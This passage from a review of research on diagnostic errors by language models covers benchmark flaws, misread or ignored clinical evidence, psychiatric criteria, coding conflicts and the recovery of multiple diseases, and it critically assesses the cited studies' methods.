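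The labels are a bigger problem because they are billing codes for the whole stay, while the models received only the first day's data. A patient who caught pneumonia on day five counts as having pneumonia, although nothing in that data could have shown it. Some diagnoses, such as degeneration of the spine in the neck, would be hard to make from these measurements on any day. Doctors normally confirm that condition with a scan, and the models received no scans or doctors' notes. The team also filled some gaps in the records with average values, so a test that nobody ran could look like a normal result.

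How the team chose pairs makes this worse. It matched patients who were nearly identical on the 20 measurements that best predict the disease, so many pairs may not have differed on the findings that distinguish it from similar diseases. The second patient also only had to lack the disease, not have one that is easily confused with it.

The crucial question is therefore whether a good doctor could have told the diseases in each pair apart. Three physicians, each with at least eight years' experience, reviewed sample cases using only the structured data, and all agreed that the data were enough for a reliable diagnosis. But they were contributors to the study, and Yu and colleagues report no accuracy score for them. The agreement statistic in the paper (0.95, where 1 is perfect) concerns the physicians' ratings of how useful the measurements were, not the accuracy of their diagnoses.

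The error analysis also has oddities. In one printed example, GPT-4o supports its answer with a numbered diagnosis field from the patient's record, which suggests that some inputs contained a coded diagnosis. In several other examples labelled as errors, a model answers yes in the task where every patient has the disease, so yes should have been correct. The study is decent evidence that these models often give similar patients the same answer, but it is poor evidence of how much better a doctor would do, and its shares of the four error types are rough at best.

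### Clues that models ignore or misread

In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found related errors when they gave models full case descriptions. They took 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms from Chinese casebooks, excluding any they could find online. They put each case to seven models four times and classified the 928 wrong answers. Five gastroenterologists classified 224 errors of their own.

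| Main cause of error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a key clue | 39.1% | 72.9% | 10.7% |
| Misread a key clue | 54.7% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Lacked the knowledge | 0% | 4.2% | 64.3% |

The physicians erred mostly because they did not know the disease, which was often outside their specialty, while the better models almost always knew it but mishandled the evidence. In 2005, Graber and his colleagues found that internists' errors, like the models', seldom came from ignorance. The comparison between the physicians and the models is a little unfair to the physicians, since people judging their own mistakes may find it easier to accept that they didn't know a disease than that they overlooked a clue. It also does not show which group made more errors. The best model listed a correct or useful diagnosis far more often than the physicians did.

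Language models can misread a clue because of how the patient phrases it. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), researchers rewrote cases in two patient voices while keeping the medical facts the same. In one dementia case, eight of eleven models chose Pick's disease, which affects the front and sides of the brain, when given the clinical wording. When the patient used a metaphor, eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, because they mistook the metaphor for a symptom. All twelve models in the study were less accurate with each of the rewritten voices. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers could not detect that they were any less prone to this kind of misreading.

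### Findings that are absent

The absence of a finding is also evidence, as when the feverish woman's clear chest X-ray counted against pneumonia. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) found in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* that models often fail to use such evidence. They tested Doubao 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K1.5 and a medical model, Leftdoctor GPT 3.5, on 28 cases of COPD and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and airways. Each model first gave three ranked diagnoses from the patient's history, then a final diagnosis after seeing the examination and test results.

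The four models made 55 wrong final diagnoses in the polychondritis cases, and reviewers found 61 reasoning errors in them. The most common error, with 21 instances (34%), was neglecting negative evidence, such as a negative laboratory result that should have counted against a competing diagnosis. In another 14, the model failed to recognise a specific feature of the disease. In the COPD cases, the models made only 12 wrong diagnoses, ten because they missed a specific feature and none because they neglected negative evidence. These numbers are small, and Leftdoctor GPT alone made 10 of the 21 errors involving negative evidence.

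A newer model had the opposite fault and gave absent findings too much weight. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 between June and August 2026. The revised Geneva score estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism by adding points. If the feverish woman with the new knee had a heart rate of 104 and her swollen calf was tender, she would get 2 points for recent surgery, 5 for her heart rate and 4 for the calf. Her total would be 11, the minimum for the high-risk group. Without the calf findings, she would have 7 points and be at intermediate risk.

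When asked to weight the findings, the model gave every finding its published points all 20 times. Heston and Hwang then had it classify patients with all 384 possible combinations of findings as low, intermediate or high risk, without naming the score. When they listed the findings that were present and added that everything else was absent, the model agreed with the score on 62.6% of patients. When they stated each absent finding separately, agreement dropped to 41.7%. The model called 1.4% of the 217 high-risk patients low risk with the first wording and 24.2% with the second.

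The score can be wrong about a patient, so an answer that disagrees with it is not always a mistake. But both descriptions contained the same facts, so when the model's answers to them differed, at least one was wrong. When the researchers repeated a wording, about a quarter of patients changed category, but the gap between the two wordings appeared in both runs. The longer description may have caused some of the errors simply by being longer. The result is awkward for clinicians because a careful note records what the patient does not have.

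### Common diseases and rare ones

Models do much better on common diseases than on rare ones. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the four models' final diagnoses were right in 82 to 93% of COPD cases and in 25 to 79% of polychondritis cases. This gap may not mean that models simply guess the common disease, for two reasons.

Favouring the common disease is correct until the evidence for the rare one outweighs the difference in frequency. In the first example, a finding has to be more than nine times as likely in B before B becomes the better answer. The reviewers therefore counted a "frequency-based matching bias" only where a model had identified clues to the rare disease and still chose a common one. They found 9 such errors among the 61, none of them by DeepSeek-V3. This bias explains fewer of the errors than neglected negative evidence does.

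The two diseases differ in more than frequency. COPD mainly affects the lungs, while polychondritis can affect several organs at once. In 8 of the 61 errors, the model failed to connect findings from different organs, so a common disease with symptoms in several organs might have been just as hard to diagnose.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) excluded common diseases from the possible answers. They gave five open models the findings of 145 hospital patients, about 128 findings each, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed 40% of the rare diseases that the patients had. Most patients had at least one finding typical of the disease that the model missed, so the researchers attribute the misses to how models rank candidates. But one match among 128 findings is weak evidence, because a single finding can fit more than 1,000 rare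 diseases. The models did better when more of a patient's findings matched the textbook description. This suggests that much of the difficulty with rare diseases lies in picking out a few useful findings from many useless ones, even when common diseases are excluded.

### Errors of timing and stage

Some easily confused diseases differ mainly in how quickly they develop. Acute and chronic cholecystitis are both inflammation of the gallbladder, but the acute form develops within hours or days and may need urgent surgery. In *ClinBench-HPB* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a test on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, DeepSeek-V3 missed the short onset in one patient's record and diagnosed acute cholecystitis as chronic. This single example does not show how often models make this mistake.

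There are counts for errors of stage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, had ten models diagnose written cases and asked experienced doctors to review the answers. Two kinds of error stood out:

- Models left out a stage or risk grade that the diagnosis needed, or gave the wrong one. This happened in 7 of 27 relevant cases for DeepSeek-R1, the best model, and in 20 of 27 for the worst. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both gave stage 3 for a patient with stage 5 kidney disease, which is kidney failure.
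- Models invented stages without any clinical basis, such as "acute appendicitis Grade 0". Qwen2.5-72B did this in 42 of 43 relevant cases, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 in 18, GPT-4o in 11, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B in only one.

An invented stage may do little harm if the doctor notices that it does not exist. A wrong but plausible stage is more dangerous, because a patient with kidney failure may need dialysis or a transplant, while a patient at stage 3 usually does not.

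### Look-alikes in a test of newer models

All the models in these comparisons except Claude Opus 4.8 are at least a year old, so some of the errors may now be rarer. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models saw microscope images of diseased tissue, usually with a note of where in the body it came from, and chose among ten diagnoses. In 178 of the 436 teaching cases, the wrong options included a disease that pathologists classically confuse with the right one.

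When the four commercial models got one of these 178 cases wrong, they picked a classic look-alike 33 to 45% of the time. Choosing evenly among the wrong options would have given about 15%. Twenty-eight open models, which were much less accurate overall, picked a look-alike in 27% of their errors. One would expect this pattern if, as models improve, they stop making easy mistakes before they stop confusing similar diseases.

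The best of the four models chose the right diagnosis 78% of the time. But no model got more than 62% of cases right under all ten orderings of the options, so the order sometimes affected which disease a model chose. The test used textbook examples and gave the models no patient history or other test results, so it doesn't measure how often they would confuse diseases in a full clinical case. Even so, a large share of their errors involved diseases that are easily confused.

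### Tested causes and guesses

The strongest evidence about causes comes from experiments that changed one aspect of how a case was presented and kept the medical facts the same. Listing absent findings separately, putting a complaint in a patient's own words and reordering the options all changed the models' diagnoses.

The error categories are less certain. Reviewers in the gastrointestinal and Chinese studies agreed well, but that shows only that they applied the categories consistently. They judged the models' written explanations, which may not match the calculations that produced the answers. Yang and colleagues found invented details in 685 of 1,876 responses, often in support of the diagnosis, but for most models these responses were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

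Claims about the models' inner workings are mostly conjecture. Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to "statistical shortcuts", and Wang and colleagues suggest that associations learned from training text bias models towards common diseases, but neither team examined a model's internals. The idea is plausible because, as one paper's title puts it, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability" (the probability that a patient has a disease before a test is done).

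Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested a simple version of the idea with a program that counts how often each candidate disease's name appears near each of the patient's symptoms in a huge collection of text, then combines the counts with Bayes' rule as if the symptoms were independent. On 719 exam questions with five options, the program got 46.7% right using the training text of OLMo 7B, a small model, while OLMo got 44.1%. Using a reconstruction of the training text of LLaMA 65B, an older model, the program got 44.5%, while LLaMA got 47.0%.

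The models and the program mostly did not get the same questions right, as they should have if they worked the same way. OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of questions, compared with the 20.6% expected from two unrelated methods with the same scores. Word association can therefore produce a similar score even if the model doesn't reach its answers that way. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

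A more telling experiment would change only the finding that distinguishes the diseases in a case and measure whether the model's probabilities shift as much as Bayes' rule requires. *BayesPath* (2026) cites earlier work of roughly this kind, in which models received evidence in steps. The models' probabilities departed from the correct values and stopped improving early, even as more evidence came in.

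## Can models apply the formal rules that separate similar psychiatric disorders?

Psychiatry is well suited to testing whether models can apply formal rules, because a written rule often makes a single fact decisive between two disorders. It is also a hard test of diagnosis in general. Doctors in other fields can often use laboratory tests or scans, while psychiatrists have to interpret behaviour, symptoms and what patients choose to tell them (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026, *Ask Before You Diagnose*). Many disorders share most of their symptoms, and DSM-5 often separates them by how long the symptoms last and in what order they appear.

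### The two-week rule

Both severe depression and schizoaffective disorder, which combines the symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of depression or mania, can cause delusions or hallucinations. For schizoaffective disorder, DSM-5 requires delusions or hallucinations for at least two weeks without a major mood episode. If they occur only while the patient is depressed, the diagnosis is major depression with psychotic features. In schizoaffective disorder, mood episodes must also be present for most of the illness, which separates it from schizophrenia.

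Take an invented patient who hears voices and believes that her neighbours are poisoning her. She has never been manic, and no drug or physical illness explains her symptoms. Her diagnosis depends on the dates:

| Depressed | Psychotic | Psychotic but not depressed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 3–10 | Never | Major depression with psychotic features |
| Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 3–13 | 3 weeks | Schizoaffective disorder |
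| Weeks 51–60 | Weeks 1–60 | 50 weeks | Schizophrenia |

In week 10 the first two histories are still identical, so no psychiatrist could choose between them with certainty. By week 14 a psychiatrist could tell them apart, but only if someone asks whether the voices stopped when her mood lifted. Both diagnoses remain possible if the note lists her symptoms without dates, because it doesn't show whether the voices continued after her mood improved.

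### Testing the rules on invented patients

*MENTALBENCH* (2026), which researchers in South Korea first released in February, tests rules of this kind on a large scale. With a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, the team turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a knowledge graph, a network that links each disorder to its symptoms, minimum durations and exclusions. The graph also has 87 entries for pairs of similar disorders, each stating what raises the doubt and which fact settles it. The team drew symptom profiles from the graph, and three language models wrote them up as 24,750 cases, each with four possible diagnoses:

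- Chart summaries (type 1, 1,725 cases) are written like a doctor's notes and meet all the criteria for one disorder.
- Patient accounts (type 2, 3,450 cases) describe one disorder in everyday language and leave some symptoms out.
- Ambiguous cases (type 3, 6,525 cases) fit two disorders and lack the fact that would separate them. The model has to name both.
- Resolved cases (type 4, 13,050 cases) include that fact, so only one diagnosis is correct.

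Two published versions of a case describe a nurse who has felt low for two months, smells decay that nobody else can smell and believes they have a special gift. The correct diagnosis is schizophrenia if the smell and the belief are present every day, whatever the nurse's mood, and major depression with psychotic features if they disappear on good days.

For ambiguous and resolved cases alike, the models had to choose "one or more" answers, and only the exact set counted as correct.

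| Model | Chart summaries | Patient accounts | Ambiguous | Resolved | Resolved: right diagnosis plus a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 91% | 15% | 75% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 90% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 88% | 35% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85% | 84% | 54% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 83% | 53% | 18% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 84% | 53% | 9% | 87% |

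The last column is an estimate from the published scores. It is the share of resolved cases in which the model's answer included the right diagnosis, minus the share in which the model gave only that diagnosis.

All six models did well when they had to pick one disorder. On the harder cases, the three commercial models usually gave a single diagnosis, so they did badly when two were still possible. The three open models often gave several diagnoses, even when a fact in the case ruled one out.

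A model can score well on ambiguous cases by naming two disorders every time, so that score needs to be read together with its score on resolved cases, where a deciding fact separates the disorders. A model that ignores the deciding fact, names both disorders in a share *p* of cases and otherwise picks one of the two at random will get *p* of the ambiguous cases right and (1 − *p*) ÷ 2 of the resolved ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 15% of the ambiguous cases right, which predicts about 42% on resolved ones, but it got 75%. GPT-5.1 got 70% on resolved cases, compared with a predicted 39%. Both must be using the deciding fact. Gemma got 9%, compared with a predicted 24%, so its score is no evidence that it uses the fact.

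The researchers also told models that only one answer was correct, which sharply improved performance on the resolved cases. The models can therefore often identify which of two disorders fits better, but without the hint many do not rule out the other. A clinician cannot supply that hint without knowing in advance how many disorders a patient has.

In the resolved cases, models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder, which is distress after a stressful event that doesn't meet the criteria for a major depressive episode. A patient who meets the full criteria is diagnosed with major depression, even if a divorce or a lost job triggered the episode. Models also confused major depression with bipolar disorder. That distinction depends on whether the patient's manic symptoms amount to a full episode, now or in the past. Models frequently missed persistent depressive disorder,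 which lasts at least two years, and mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar I disorder with psychotic features.

### Problems with the answer key

Some of these errors may come from the test's wording, because "one or more answers" is ambiguous. If it means concurrent diagnoses, a model should never choose both major depression and bipolar I disorder, which exclude each other. If it means a differential, the model should choose both while both remain possible. *MENTALBENCH* scores the answers as possibilities, but its error analysis describes a missing answer as a missed comorbidity, as if the patient had both disorders.

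The published examples raise further doubts. In one ambiguous case, the patient believes that a colleague is sending romantic signals and feels bugs under the skin. The answer key requires both schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder, although the text mentions no trauma. In another case, it requires both generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder for a patient whose worries jump from one subject to the next, although the text describes no obsessions or compulsions. A model that named only one disorder in either case would lose the point, even though that would be a sensible answer.

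The key is also inconsistent with DSM-5 rules on duration and number of symptoms. Schizophrenia requires signs of illness for six months, but the nurse has been ill for two. A sample profile for major depression lists four depressive symptoms, but the team's graph requires five. The team deliberately shortened these profiles because patients rarely list every symptom. However, the choice between major depression and adjustment disorder depends on whether the patient meets the full criteria, so a shortened profile can lead to the wrong diagnosis.

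The psychiatrist and psychologist who helped build the test rated 220 of the cases. Their average ratings for whether a case supported its official answer were lowest for the ambiguous cases, at 4.2 and 4.0 out of 5, among the four types. There is no score for psychiatrists answering the same questions.

Invented cases are still useful for testing whether a model follows a rule, because researchers can add the deciding fact and know which answer should follow. The scores on resolved cases are therefore reasonable evidence of whether models follow the rules. The scores on ambiguous cases probably exaggerate how often commercial models settle on one diagnosis too early, and real notes are a better guide to how often this happens.

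### Do models ask for what is missing?

Presacan and colleagues built the Safe-Psych test (July 2026) from 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, which they anonymised and translated into English. They divided each note into up to five parts, in this order: symptoms on admission, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the first part at which they had enough information for a diagnosis, or judged that even the whole note was not enough. A third settled disagreements.

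Nine models then read the notes part by part. When the psychiatrists thought the first part was not enough for a diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 24B asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the medical model Med42 in fewer than 10%. This measure is a little harsh, because the prompt asked for a diagnosis, though it also mentioned that more information might follow. Under this prompt, models made most diagnoses too early, which in a doctor would be called premature closure, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time.

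Explicitly allowing the models to abstain did not solve the problem. When given the whole note and told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, GPT-5.4 still diagnosed 70% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient, and it declined to diagnose 14% of those whose notes were sufficient. Mistral diagnosed only 24% of the patients with insufficient notes but declined to diagnose 58% of those with sufficient ones.

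Mistral declines to diagnose much more often than GPT-5.4, but it is hardly better at telling sufficient notes from insufficient ones. It declined 76% of insufficient notes and 58% of sufficient ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. GPT-5.4 declined 30% and 14%, a gap of 16 points, so when it declines, the odds that information is missing only about double (30 ÷ 14 ≈ 2). More reasoning did not help much. In the part-by-part version, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24% of insufficient cases with reasoning switched off and 23% with the largest reasoning allowance. With that allowance, it also declined about 71% of sufficient cases.

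These figures are somewhat uncertain because the psychiatrists judged only about 9% of the notes insufficient, and because GPT-5.4 itself sorted the models' answers into diagnoses, questions and refusals, with good but imperfect agreement with human raters. The study may have undercounted premature diagnoses, since the psychiatrists marked the point of sufficient information after reading the whole note, and hindsight may have led them to mark it too early.

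### Errors on real records

Models are much better at recognising the broad type of disorder than the exact one. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 712 hospital records covering 76 disorders in 16 categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right category for 81% of patients and the right disorder for 60%. GPT-5.1 was right for 81% and 54%. When GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis on the Romanian notes, it got the broad group right 86% of the time and the specific code right 41% of the time.

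The two models in the hospital-record study did especially badly on groups in which the disorders differ in their course over time. They scored 40% and 38% on mood disorders, and 34% and 41% on schizophrenia and related disorders, compared with 88% and 85% on obsessive-compulsive and related disorders. They did even worse on disorders of bodily distress, so timing is not the only difficulty.

Twelve psychiatrists reviewed 360 of the wrong answers, with one psychiatrist per answer. In 25% the model had identified the symptoms but drawn the wrong conclusion, in 22% it had listed candidates without finding the right one, and in 21% it had left out symptoms. The published percentages imply that at most about a fifth of the errors were "overprediction", meaning several diagnoses with no clear main one. But Sun and colleagues had excluded patients with more than one disorder and asked for a single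 answer, so their study provides little evidence of how often models name too many disorders when allowed to give several.

The researchers also trained a small model to choose a category, list candidate disorders and then compare them against the diagnostic criteria. The model scored 47% on identifying the exact disorder after ordinary training on patient cases, and 64% after training that included worked examples of these comparisons. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct steps then raised the score to 70%. This suggests that models can learn to apply the rules better, although the worked examples also exposed the model to more of the criteria, which may explain part of the gain.

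Simply asking models to reason step by step lowered their diagnostic scores in an earlier test, *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covered 16 models of the GPT-4 generation and 300 inpatients from three Chinese hospitals. Misjudged symptoms caused 64% of the errors in the main diagnosis. Misjudged course caused 18%, often because a model confused a first depressive episode with recurrent depression. When the models had to compare the main diagnosis with similar disorders, misjudged course became the largest cause of errors, at 33%, and misunderstood criteria caused another 21%. In some cases, a model noted the patient's repeated depressive episodes but still did not diagnose recurrent depression.

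The same researchers had 60 psychiatrists work on cases with and without a model's help. With help, the average score of the 20 junior psychiatrists rose from 22.9 to 26.3 points, partly because they wrote more complete differentials. The senior psychiatrists also improved, but their gain could be due to chance. A model that applies the rules poorly can still remind inexperienced doctors of disorders to consider.

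### When psychiatrists disagree

Disagreement between psychiatrists explains some of the models' errors in the Romanian study, but not most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the psychiatrists. When both psychiatrists thought a note sufficient, they gave the same specific code in 80% of cases and the same broad group in 90%, while GPT-5.4 scored 41% on specific codes. The models were less accurate on the cases that divided the psychiatrists, so some of their errors reflect how hard the cases were. Agreement also varied greatly by disorder. When at least one psychiatrist diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92% of cases, compared with 69% for paranoid schizophrenia and 37% for unspecified acute psychosis.

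Psychiatrists can also agree on the rule but disagree about the facts, such as whether a week of high spirits amounted to a manic episode. If the note states that it did, a model that still diagnoses major depressive disorder has misapplied the manual.

The harm from misapplying a rule depends on how it affects treatment. The two-week limit is a convention, and patients just short of it and just past it may get the same antipsychotic and antidepressant for a while. Missing a past manic episode is more serious, because an antidepressant can make mania worse. In *PsychBench*, a third of the models' medication errors were treatments that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often antidepressants for people with pronounced manic or psychotic symptoms.

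## What goes wrong when a model must name several diseases at once?

A model that has to name all of a patient's diseases can make two opposite errors. It can assert diseases that cannot coexist, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, or it can treat compatible diseases as alternatives and omit one, for example by diagnosing the feverish woman with influenza and leaving out her embolism. An instruction that reduces one error can increase the other. A model told to give only its best explanation will not list both types of diabetes, but it will miss either the embolism or the influenza. A model told to list everything it suspects may include both the embolism and the influenza, but may also list both types of diabetes. Researchers have studied omitted diseases in detail but have done little to measure how often models assert impossible pairs.

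### Impossible pairs

In *Memorize and Rank*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in programs that predict a patient's next diagnoses from past ones, which can lead to pairs of diagnoses that can't both be true. These programs typically learned each disease individually, so they often missed how diseases depend on one another. They then predicted every disease that scored above a fixed threshold, and tended to predict too many. Ma and colleagues' model instead ranks an end marker among the diagnosis codes and predicts only the codes above it. In training, it is also given some of a visit's diagnoses and has to predict the rest, which should teach it which diseases tend to occur together. But nothing in the procedure prevents the model from predicting an impossible pair.

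Language models can also record a suspected disease as a confirmed one. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, had models from 2024 assign codes to outpatient notes. The models often coded conditions that the doctor only suspected, although outpatient coders should record only confirmed ones. If a note reads "type 1 or type 2 diabetes, antibodies pending", a model that makes this error could record both types as concurrent diagnoses when the doctor meant them as alternatives.

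A misread test result could also put two mutually exclusive diagnoses in one chart. In one case, a model mistook haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and assigned a false diabetes code. If such an error added a false type 2 code to the chart of a patient with type 1 diabetes, the chart would list both types. Yuan and colleagues do not know how common such misreadings are.

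Coding studies could easily count impossible pairs of codes by checking each record against the Excludes1 notes, but recent ones count other errors. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave six models tools to search the official code lists and guidelines. The share of submitted codes that were correct ranged from 36% (Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5) to 56% (Claude Opus 4.6). Among injury and accident codes, the models had looked up the official entry for 74 to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. Access to the rules did not prevent wrong codes, but these figures do not show how many wrong codes contradicted another code in the same record.

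Other studies leave the same gap:

- Yu's coding system, Hybrid-Code v2, blocks Excludes1 pairs. But the "hallucination" rates of 6 to 18% that Yu reports for rival models count only codes that do not exist. A record with real codes for both types of diabetes would count as free of such errors.
- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, warn that language models' output may violate coding rules. The rules they supply to their own model cover the order of codes and which codes to combine or add, not which codes exclude each other.
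- *Generating Electronic Health Records with Multiple Data Types and Constraints* (2020) describes the problem in an older kind of model that generates artificial patient records. These models broke rules about which entries fit together, so the researchers added a penalty for violations during training.
- Kesmen and colleagues had a list of impossible pairs that clinicians had checked, and about 19,000 sets of diagnoses from six models to compare with it, but they report no such count.

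No one seems to have measured well how often language models give pairs of diagnoses that cannot both be true. The psychiatric test *MENTALBENCH* comes closest, but its instructions are ambiguous, so a model may have listed a second disorder only as a possibility. A useful study would ask models for confirmed diagnoses only, count the records with at least one impossible pair, and make the same count in records coded by people.

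### Amalgamated hallucination

A model can also get every diagnosis right and still mix up information about the diseases. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amalgamated hallucination" for an answer that merges unrelated information into something incoherent. In the paper's invented example, a model recommends that a patient with type 2 diabetes and a skin infection put insulin on the skin for five days to treat both.

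The two diagnoses in this example are correct and compatible. The error is in the treatment, which combines the insulin for one disease with the ointment for the other, so that insulin is applied to the skin. Listing both types of diabetes on a chart is a different error, which fits better under what Kim and colleagues call "diagnostic hallucination", a category that includes proposing an incorrect diagnosis. A program that checks only for incompatible diagnoses would miss the treatment error.

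### How CLIMB builds patients with several diseases

The most detailed evidence on the opposite error, in which a model omits a disease that the patient has, comes from *CLIMB*, which Kesmen and colleagues released in September 2026. Its artificial patients have one to four diseases each and come from two sources. The first, DDXPlus, is a collection of artificial records covering 49 diseases linked to cough, sore throat or breathing difficulty, with one target disease per record. The second, ePOCT+, is a set of decision rules for treating sick children in primary care.

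To build a DDXPlus patient, the program picks diseases according to how common they are and how often they occur together, leaving out impossible pairs. It then picks a record for each disease, matched for sex and roughly for age, and merges the findings. If either record contains a symptom, the patient has it. If the records rate pain at 3 and 6, the patient's pain is 6. If they contain contradictory answers to a question that allows only one, the program tries other records. For ePOCT+, the program instead combines the findings that the decision rules require for each disease.

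Every disease must keep at least one finding that no other disease in the patient produces. The program also adds one or two unrelated complaints, since real patients have those too. The team made 800 simulated patients from each source, with 200 for each number of diseases.

Six models then diagnosed every patient in two ways. In the full-record version, the model received all the findings at once. In the interview version, it received the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and could ask up to 20 questions of another language model playing the patient. In both versions, the model chose from a list of possible diagnoses. The interview prompt included a warning that the patient might have several diseases and an instruction not to stop after finding one.

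The main score is exact-set recovery, the share of cases in which a model names all of a patient's diseases and no others.

### Few complete answers

No model named the exact set of diseases in more than 10% of interviews, averaged over patients with one to four diseases. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 10% on ePOCT+, and GPT-5.6 reached 8% on both ePOCT+ and DDXPlus. When models had the full record, the best result was 26%, by Gemini on DDXPlus.

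Performance falls steeply as the number of diseases grows, which the averages don't show. The table shows exact-set recovery on DDXPlus. The classifier in the last column is a simple statistical program that Kesmen and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Diseases | GPT-5.6, interview | GPT-5.6, full record | Best of the six models, full record | Classifier, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 76.5% | 99.5% |
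| 2 | 6% | 10% | 23% | 91% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 got only 30% of single-disease patients exactly right, although they had no second disease to miss. Missing additional diseases therefore cannot be the only cause of its low scores. When a patient had one disease, the six models usually found it but added others, giving about two diagnoses on average. They missed a larger share of diseases as the number per patient grew. With the full record, they found 89% of diseases that occurred alone and 55% of those in patients with four diseases. At the single-disease rate, they would have found about 3.5 of the four on average, but they found 2.2.

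The models were also poor at judging how many diseases to name. Given the full record of a patient with two diseases, they named exactly two 28% of the time, and fewer than half of those answers were right. In a smaller test of interviews, telling the models the correct number did not prevent the steep fall.

Tests that require only one diagnosis would not detect most of these errors. A model can pass such a test by naming any one of a patient's four diseases, even if it misses the other three.

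### What the classifier's score means

The classifier scored 91% and GPT-5.6 scored 10%, but this gap does not show that a doctor would score anywhere near 91%. Kesmen and colleagues report no scores for doctors. The classifier was trained on nearly 80,000 patients generated by the same program as the test patients, so it could learn exactly how often that program assigns each finding to each disease. GPT-5.6 had to rely on general medical knowledge. The classifier's 99 to 100% on ePOCT+ is even weaker evidence of how a doctor would score, because 43% of newly generated patients were identical to one in the test. The classifier's results do show that the records usually contain enough information to identify the diseases.

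Exact-set scoring is also strict. Someone who found each of four diseases with 90% probability, independently and without adding any wrong ones, would name the full set only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Some labels also overlap. DDXPlus lists both influenza and upper respiratory tract infection, and a model that names both for a patient with influenza is marked wrong, although the second label is redundant rather than false. The combined findings of two diseases may even fit a third that is missing from the answer key, as with the overlapping headache criteria.

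Results are better, but still not good, when partly correct answers get credit. The Jaccard score does this by dividing the number of diagnoses that the answer and the key share by the number that appear in either. If a patient has influenza and embolism and the model lists influenza and pneumonia, the score is 1/3. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46 with the full record and 0.29 in interviews.

Two features of the set-up may have made the models look worse than they are. The team ran them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, partly to save money and partly because earlier research had found that reasoning does not prevent errors from building up in long conversations. The second reason does not apply to the full-record test, which involves no conversation. The model playing the patient also wrongly answered about one in six questions about absent findings when the team screened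 it on ten records, so some interviews probably contained false symptoms.

The use of artificial patients is also a limit, because merging two records does not reproduce how diseases interact. In a real patient, one disease can change how another looks, and treatment for the first can hide signs of the second. The steep fall in scores is good evidence that these models find several diseases harder than one, but the percentages do not estimate how often the models would fail in a clinic, and stronger models have since appeared.

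### Poor questions and misread answers

A model can miss a disease because it never asks about it or because it misreads the evidence it collects. To separate these causes, Kesmen and colleagues built a smaller group of patients, in which 168 had one of seven respiratory diseases and 168 had two. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a menu of 49, and the answers came directly from the record, so no simulated patient could get them wrong. For comparison, a decision tree, a program that picks each question based on earlier answers, used the same menu.

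The team then passed the answers from each set of questions to both GPT-5.6 and a classifier. For patients with two diseases, exact-set recovery was:

| Source of the answers | Read by GPT-5.6 | Read by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 14% | 46% |
| The decision tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
| Full record | 26% | 79% |

GPT-5.6's choice of questions and its reading of the answers both lowered its score. Its questions led to worse results than the tree's, whichever program read the answers, even though it asked far more of them. It used all 20 questions in 334 of the 336 consultations, while the tree needed an average of 7.5 for patients with two diseases. Better questions raised GPT-5.6's score by only about 10 points, while having the classifier read the answers to GPT-5.6's own questions raised it by 32. The 32-point gain probably exaggerates how badly GPT-5.6 reads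 evidence, because the classifier had also trained on patients from the same source.

Some of these patients arguably don't have two separate diseases. One of the 21 disease pairs is acute and chronic rhinosinusitis (inflammation of the nose and sinuses), which a doctor might record as a flare-up of the chronic disease. But even when the team left out both rhinosinusitis labels, GPT-5.6's questions fell further behind the tree's for patients with two diseases than for patients with one.

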